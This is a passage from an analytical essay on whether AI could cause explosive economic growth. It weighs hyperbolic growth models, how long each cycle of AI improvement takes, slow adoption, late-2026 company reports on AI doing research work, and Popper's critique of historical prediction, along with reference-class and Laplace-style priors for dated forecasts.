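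MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a less favourable calculation, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that research gets harder to divide as more workers are added, so technology growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If effort grows 5-fold each year, or about ten million-fold over a decade, technology growth rises from 1.5% to 19.6% a year by the end of the decade. It averages about 10.6%, which amounts to some 70 years of progress at the old rate. These figures do not allow for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case is no longer clear if research is this hard to divide. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how well millions of researchers can work in parallel, which cannot be inferred from the growth of computing.

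MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up manufacturing. A robot that costs $100,000 and works five times the hours of someone earning $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months. If its owners spent all the returns on more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year. This is a prediction about physical production. Measured output might grow more slowly, because goods that become very cheap make up a smaller share of it.

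### How long each cycle takes

In the hyperbolic equation, improvement is continuous, but a new AI system takes time to design and train. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

In the table, capability starts at 1 and the first cycle takes 12 months. In the second column, capability doubles each cycle. In the third, the multiple doubles each cycle, from 2 to 4 to 8. In the last two columns, capability again doubles each cycle, but each cycle takes half as long as the one before. In one of these two columns, no cycle can be shorter than one month.

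| Months | Cycles stay at 12 months | Cycles stay at 12 months, gains grow | Cycles halve | Cycles halve, minimum one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | infinite | 32 |
| 36 | 8 | 64 | – | 131,072 |

Capability reaches infinity only in the column with no minimum cycle length, because infinitely many cycles fit into 24 months. Larger gains per cycle cannot produce this singularity if the cycles stay the same length, but adding just 1 to capability per cycle is enough if the cycles shrink fast enough. Growth can still be enormous with a minimum cycle length, as the last column shows.

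Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each cycle of AI improvement. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from human researchers, settle at a fast exponential rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off.

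The same reasoning applies to Kremer's loop between people and ideas. Children take many years to grow up and have ideas, so the loop's cycles could not have kept getting shorter. Yakovenko made a similar point about human lifetimes. Even if population followed a hyperbola closely for centuries, that was no reason to expect anything in particular in the year of the singularity.

Ord adds that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns against treating the absence of a singularity as reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

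### Slow adoption and bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories took about 40 years to become much more productive, because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be especially slow where dangerous mistakes give organisations good reason to be careful.

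Historians of electrification have much better records than anyone studying the year 1. The time factories took to reorganise around electric motors is a strong argument against expecting world output to surge soon after a technical breakthrough. It is a weaker argument against fast progress inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools within weeks. Capable AI systems might also help with the reorganising, which electric motors couldn't do, though laws, liability and people's trust would still limit its speed.

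*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes an economic case against forecasts of 30% annual growth, though its author expects AI to speed up science dramatically. A pizzeria that invests its profits in making pizza more cheaply may grow faster and faster for a while. Eventually people have all the pizza they want and spend their money on other things, which better pizza ovens don't help to make. Rapid growth in one industry therefore needn't spread to the whole economy.

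A related problem is that spending shifts towards whatever remains hard to automate. Televisions have become cheap, while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. As automation spreads, the sectors with the slowest productivity growth matter more for overall growth.

The same thing can happen within research. If AI does a share f of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%. This is why AI can perform impressively on many research tasks while overall progress speeds up only modestly. The last few tasks also matter a great deal, since going from 90% to 99% would raise the speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold.

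The Foundation for American Innovation also offers a rival reading of the historical record, based on work by the economist Thomas Philippon. He found that US productivity has risen by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage, and that this amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930. If that pattern holds, AI might raise the yearly amount, so percentage growth would jump and then decline as the economy grew. But one past change is little evidence of how large the next would be, and Philippon's data come from a time when only people did research.

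### What AI companies reported in late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. A November update with the same title gives success rates for agents working without help. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

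Results varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

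People still supplied most of the main ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of the researchers worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

The amount of AI work has grown far more than measured progress. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the technology site ixbt.com. If an agent's day of work contributed as much as a person's, research effort would have risen 6.7-fold. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value for ψ, that would make progress about four times as fast.

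On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, however, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two cover different periods. Most of the increase in agents' work also came after May 2026, so its full effect may not show yet. Still, either an agent's day of work is currently worth much less than a researcher's, or something other than labour is holding research back. OpenAI named computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate as likely bottlenecks.

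Google was more cautious in its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It found no significant overall speed-up in AI research, as ixbt.com reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but researchers handed over only 11.9% of code changes completely in September, up from 7.5% in April. If every change took equal effort and AI saved no time on the others, this would make coding about 14% faster.

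Google also tracked its Gemini models on an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the figures are compatible with both no speed-up and a fairly substantial one. Google attributed its newest model's above-trend result to investment and computing power.

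Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident at the end of November. He told the Financial Times that the lab was releasing models faster and making them better because of advances in AI systems helping to build their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may have been thinking of models released after the October report. But he gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026) points out, so his remark adds little to the measurements.

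### Which claims this evidence can test

Company data provide fairly direct evidence that AI systems can increasingly do research tasks. It is harder to establish whether this speeds up AI research as a whole, because computing power and spending have grown at the same time. A good test would compare progress with and without AI help while keeping computing power the same. If AI research effort keeps multiplying over the next few years but capabilities still improve at their old pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse will have overestimated how much that effort contributes to progress.

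Faster AI research would not show that the whole economy is about to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption could be right even if AI companies improved their models ten times as fast, and only productivity and output figures can test it. Karnofsky's point about atoms concerns limits thousands of years away, so nothing that happens in an AI company this decade is evidence for or against it.

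The companies' data also can't show why growth rose in the past. A growth explosion driven by AI would prove that a feedback loop between output and ideas can cause rapid acceleration, but the industrial revolution could still have had unrelated causes. If no explosion came, Kremer might still be right about the centuries when more food meant more people.

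## Whether a broad historical pattern can justify a dated prediction

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of human history. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that social scientists should try to predict history and can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. Snooks later made the same charge against Kurzweil. If Popper was right, better population figures and curves would not justify a dated forecast, because the mistake is inferring the future from the past.

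### Trends and the conditions behind them

Popper thought that historicists mistake trends for laws. A law holds everywhere and always, but a trend lasts only while certain conditions do. A scientific prediction needs both a law and a description of the starting conditions. Popper gives the example, quoted on the website Farnam Street, of a kind of thread that breaks under any weight above one pound. Anyone who knows this can predict that such a thread will break under two pounds. Someone who knew only that a thread had held heavier and heavier weights for years could not predict when it would break.

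Popper used population growth as one of his examples of a trend, and he wrote that a trend can last for thousands of years and still change within a decade. Three years later, von Foerster and his colleagues published their population formula. Population growth began to slow within about ten years of its publication, as parents in most of the world began to have fewer children.

Popper accepted predictions about society when they were conditional, as Hanson's forecast is. In a passage that Cold Takes quotes, Hanson wrote that a dramatic change within a century is hard to avoid if growth really comes in modes and if the next transition resembles the earlier ones. The reasoning is sound, but both conditions are in dispute, and the doubling times of past eras cannot show that either will hold.

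In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of Popper's book, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained that he often could not tell whose theory Popper was attacking. Among forecasters of acceleration, Kurzweil comes closest to the view Popper criticized, since he presents acceleration as a law that covers all of evolution. Popper's criticism applies much less to Roodman, because he published probabilities and looked for the places where his own model fails.

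### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Popper also argued that history depends heavily on what people discover, and that because nobody can scientifically predict future discoveries, nobody can predict the history that depends on them. He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A person who could describe next year's invention in full would already have invented it. Popper gave a formal proof in *The Open Universe* and credited the technique to the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

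Popper's argument seriously challenges growth forecasts, because most of the models behind them treat new ideas as the source of growth. But his conclusion is too broad, because people can often predict how much something will change without knowing the details. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Someone in 1970 could have predicted that computing would keep getting much cheaper without knowing how engineers would design the chips of 2000. Such a forecast doesn't require knowledge of future discoveries, but it still assumes that a trend will continue, and the trend may not continue if conditions change.

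Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that climate scientists make useful forecasts for 2100, and he thought that forecasts about AI are harder to make but not different in kind. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay that applies Popper's arguments to AI, answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which don't continue indefinitely as laws do.

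The contrast between climate forecasts and growth forecasts is real but smaller than the essay makes it. Warming by 2100 also depends on how much fuel people burn, which depends on politics and future inventions. Climate scientists deal with this by publishing results for several levels of emissions, and an economist can similarly calculate growth for several rates of AI progress. But physics sets fairly narrow limits on the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, and no comparable law gives the growth from a given number of researchers. The best estimates of that relationship come mostly from one country since the 1930s.

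The essay also lists "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. The essay appeared when GPT-3 was one of the leading language models. The fact that a trend can stop is not evidence that it will stop soon, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the dismissal now looks far too confident.

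Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted is strongest against forecasts that depend on an exceptional discovery. Most inventions leave the pace of growth roughly as it was, so a forecaster can safely ignore them. The inventions behind industrialisation changed that pace, and Roodman's model, fitted to data up to 1700, underestimated output in 1820. A prediction that growth will stay steady for another century faces the same difficulty, because it requires knowing that no such discovery is coming.

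### One world economy to learn from

Forecasters who take an outside view, as Kahneman and Tversky advised, don't have to predict discoveries at all. Kahneman often described a team he had joined to write a school textbook, which its members expected to finish in about two years. When asked, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

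Roodman notes that project managers and political forecasters have since adopted the outside view. He used it to challenge the reasonable expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, without assuming that it should outweigh other evidence. He also argued that anyone who says the old pattern has ended is making an extra assumption, which needs to be justified. Falling birth rates are a fairly good justification for that assumption.

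The textbook team could compare itself with many similar teams, but Roodman had only one world economy to study, with perhaps two clear accelerations. With so few cases, the forecast depends mainly on what the forecaster chooses to compare the present with.

One commenter had put belief in a technological singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson put the singularity itself in the class of new growth modes, which had arrived several times. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this dispute "reference class tennis" and complained that people search for whichever class supports their view.

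The choice of reference class can change a forecast enormously. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared superhuman AI with human intelligence, corporations and other precedents. His estimate of the probability that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them.

### Counting by years or by doublings

People who accept the same history can still make very different forecasts. Suppose growth accelerated twice in the last 10,000 years, with farming and with industry. If an acceleration is equally likely in every year, the chance of another in the next century is about 2%.

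Another way to estimate the chance of an acceleration is to count doublings of output instead of years. In Roodman's series, world output doubled about 8 times between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and about 7.5 times from then until 2019. Two accelerations in 15.5 doublings give a chance of about 13% per doubling. At 3% growth a year, output doubles just over four times in a century, which gives a 45% chance of another acceleration in that time. The evidence that farming brought a lasting acceleration is weak, so the table also shows the results if only industrialisation counts.

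| Assumption | Chance in the next century, two past accelerations | Chance if only industrialisation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in every year | 2% | 1% |
| Equally likely at every doubling of output | 45% | 25% |

Counting doublings of output seems more sensible than counting years if people cause accelerations by inventing things, because far more people do research in a decade now than did in a thousand years of early farming. Output has doubled nearly five times since 1913 without a new growth mode. This is the best argument for caution, but it is only weak evidence against the method, because if each doubling has a 13% chance of bringing a new mode, the chance of seeing none over that period is about one half.

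A forecaster could go further and assume, as Hanson did, that each acceleration comes after a similar number of doublings. Historians could defend dating the start of industry to either 1700 or 1820. If it began in 1700, it followed about eight doublings, and at 3% growth another eight will have passed by about 2029. If it began in 1820, it followed nearly nine doublings, and the next acceleration would come in about 2071.

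Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a similar method. He assumed that history had included two transformative developments, and that another was more likely in years with more technological progress. This gave a 1 in 130 chance of another such development per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 54%. Davidson used the figure as an upper limit for AGI, since AGI is only one of the developments that might transform society.

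He also considered a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the rule also implies a 50% chance in the very first year of research. He replaced it with

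chance in the next year = 1/(N + n)

where 1/N is the chance in the first year. His preferred value for N was 300, based on comparisons that included other ambitious research fields and famous mathematical conjectures.

Davidson's results depended on what he counted as a trial. With his other assumptions at their central values, he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% if each trial was a year, 8% if trials were measured by the amount of research done, and 15% if they were measured by computing power. He settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and described many of his inputs as highly subjective.

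These figures are a starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works, and Davidson expected people to adjust them based on other evidence. The rates can also go out of date. Mathematics was the comparison with the best data. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, but that rate came from a time when only people were trying to prove conjectures.

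### Why ancient data cannot pick a decade

A probability for a whole century doesn't show when in that century the change will come. Older data do little to narrow down the date. If growth is hyperbolic and B is 1, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left until the singularity date. The table compares two such dates.

| Year | Growth rate if the singularity date is 2030 | Growth rate if it is 2130 |
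|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 0.0142% | 0.0140% |
| 1 CE | 0.049% | 0.047% |
| 1000 | 0.097% | 0.088% |
| 1500 | 0.19% | 0.16% |
| 1900 | 0.77% | 0.43% |
| 2000 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 25% | 1.0% |

In the year 1, the two growth rates differ by only about 5%, while the highest published estimate of that year's population is more than twice the lowest. No plausible improvement in the ancient figures could separate the two dates, but recent figures can. World output growth of about 3% a year rules out a smooth hyperbola that ends in 2030, but not a sudden acceleration that year from a new cause.

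The dates from fitted curves depend heavily on recent data and on how researchers construct the data series. When Roodman used data only up to 2000 and replaced his own output series with De Long's, the median explosion date moved from 2031 to 2022. Hanson's two 1998 estimates of the date of the next growth mode, published four days apart, differ by about a century because he used different methods.

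The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. Ord points out that some equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, the growth rate of A could be k·log A or k·(log A)², where log is the natural logarithm. If A starts at 2.72 and initially grows by 0.1% a year in both cases, it reaches 3.02 in the first and 3.04 in the second after a century. After 1,000 years, A is infinite in the second case but only 15 in the first, where it always remains finite. Forecasters could not use historical estimates to distinguish such curves early enough to be useful.

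Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because they know the law of gravity and can measure where the comet is now. Similarly, a forecaster who wants to predict when growth will accelerate needs to know the mechanism and be able to observe how far it has progressed. For AI, the relevant measurements include how much research AI systems can do without help, how fast computing power is growing and which tasks still hold research back.

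Suppose someone thinks an acceleration is equally likely to begin in 2030 or 2130. A rise in growth around 1500 is about equally likely whichever date is right, so evidence of it leaves the odds even. But suppose AI systems are ten times as likely to do half of a company's research in 2026 if the acceleration begins in 2030 than if it begins in 2130. Seeing them do so would then move the odds to ten to one in favor of 2030. The factor of ten is made up, but the example shows why a few years of relevant measurements can be more useful for predicting the date than thousands of years of population estimates.

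A contributor to *Phase transitions and AGI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, preferred Kremer's model to Hanson's growth modes, partly because AI that can replace workers could restart the model's feedback loop between people and ideas. Forecasters could watch for such AI, but this mechanism gives them no basis for predicting a date.

Measurements of current growth are not enough to support a forecast if growth later changes speed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares Hanson's work with Nordhaus's, which looked for signs of acceleration in modern economic data, such as a rising share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital. Nordhaus concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away, whereas Hanson's long-run model allowed for explosive growth around the middle of this century. Nordhaus used the right kind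 of evidence, but he extended slow trends from before the latest AI systems, and such trends would give little warning of a sudden change.

### Assumptions about history in the AI debate

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are mostly about history and philosophy rather than technology. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "sceptics". They say both sides have to answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

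People disagree about whether a technological transformation is inevitable or only likely. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was among the more confident. In 1983 he claimed to be surer that the singularity would happen than of how it would happen, and called the process "not important". That confidence is hard to justify, because without knowing the process he had no way to check whether it was under way.

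Fisher and Severini's criticism is much weaker against modest forecasts. They say that someone who believes AGI is coming must show that machine intelligence is feasible, that history works in much the same way over long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. A forecaster who gives a probability need not be sure of any of these. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI can do nearly all research, a 40% chance that, if it can, it will do so this century, and a 50% chance that growth would then speed up greatly. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance of all three, which is still high enough to matter, and none of the three estimates requires history to follow a single pattern.

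A sceptic who puts the chance below 1% must also be very confident that at least one of the steps will fail. Fisher and Severini recognise that sceptics make assumptions too, and criticise Modis for treating S-curves as a natural law. They also concede that the case for a transformation is "not impossible", especially in its weaker form.

Fisher and Severini's criticism does apply to the sources modest forecasters use for their numbers. Bostrom, for example, relied on surveys of experts to judge when human-level AI might arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and that the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. People who already expected AGI may have been more likely to answer. If so, the average answer may mostly reflect an assumption the respondents shared, rather than independent evidence.

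Some of their questions are also easier to answer than they suggest. A forecast of economic growth depends on what AI systems can do, not on whether they are genuinely intelligent. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up their work, and statisticians can measure whether output grows faster.

Modest forecasts are hard to refute. If a forecaster gives an 18% chance of an acceleration this century, neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong. Popper described a similar habit among historicists, who claimed that the scope of their predictions made up for their lack of precision. A forecaster can avoid this problem by also predicting what should happen in the next few years.

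Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable may race to build it first, and so help bring it about. Von Foerster called for birth control in the hope that his forecast would help prevent what it predicted. The outcome depends partly on who believes the forecast, and a curve fitted to past output doesn't account for that.

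### Possibility, probability and dates

One clear example is enough to show that a large acceleration is possible, and industrialisation is one. Growth was much slower before it, so it is wrong to argue that growth must stay at a few percent because it always has. This argument doesn't depend on ancient population figures or a theory of why growth rose, but it doesn't show that another acceleration is likely.

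History can also help set a prior, the probability that someone starts with before looking at the details of the present case. In the worked example, the prior for the next century ranged from 1% to 45% depending on the method, and nobody has a decisive reason to choose one method. Someone who is 80% confident in counting by years, and would otherwise count by doublings, should take a weighted average of the two results, 2% and 45%, which gives about 11%. A person has to be very sure that doublings are irrelevant to end up close to 2%.

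Karnofsky uses history this way in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*. He cites Davidson's estimates of an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100 to argue that it should not be too surprising if transformative AI arrives soon. He is asking how much evidence people should demand before they take the idea seriously. A rough prior is enough for that, since the answer is much the same at 10% as at 30%.

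Predicting a date is much more demanding than identifying a broad pattern. Adams's date of 2025 and von Foerster's of 13 November 2026 have both passed. Neither man could check whether the process he described was on schedule, except by looking at the trend itself. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 was easier to monitor, because people could compare the price of computing with his schedule every year. A forecaster who now predicts explosive growth in 2035 should likewise specify how much research AI must be doing by 2030, and agree to move the date if it is doing much less.
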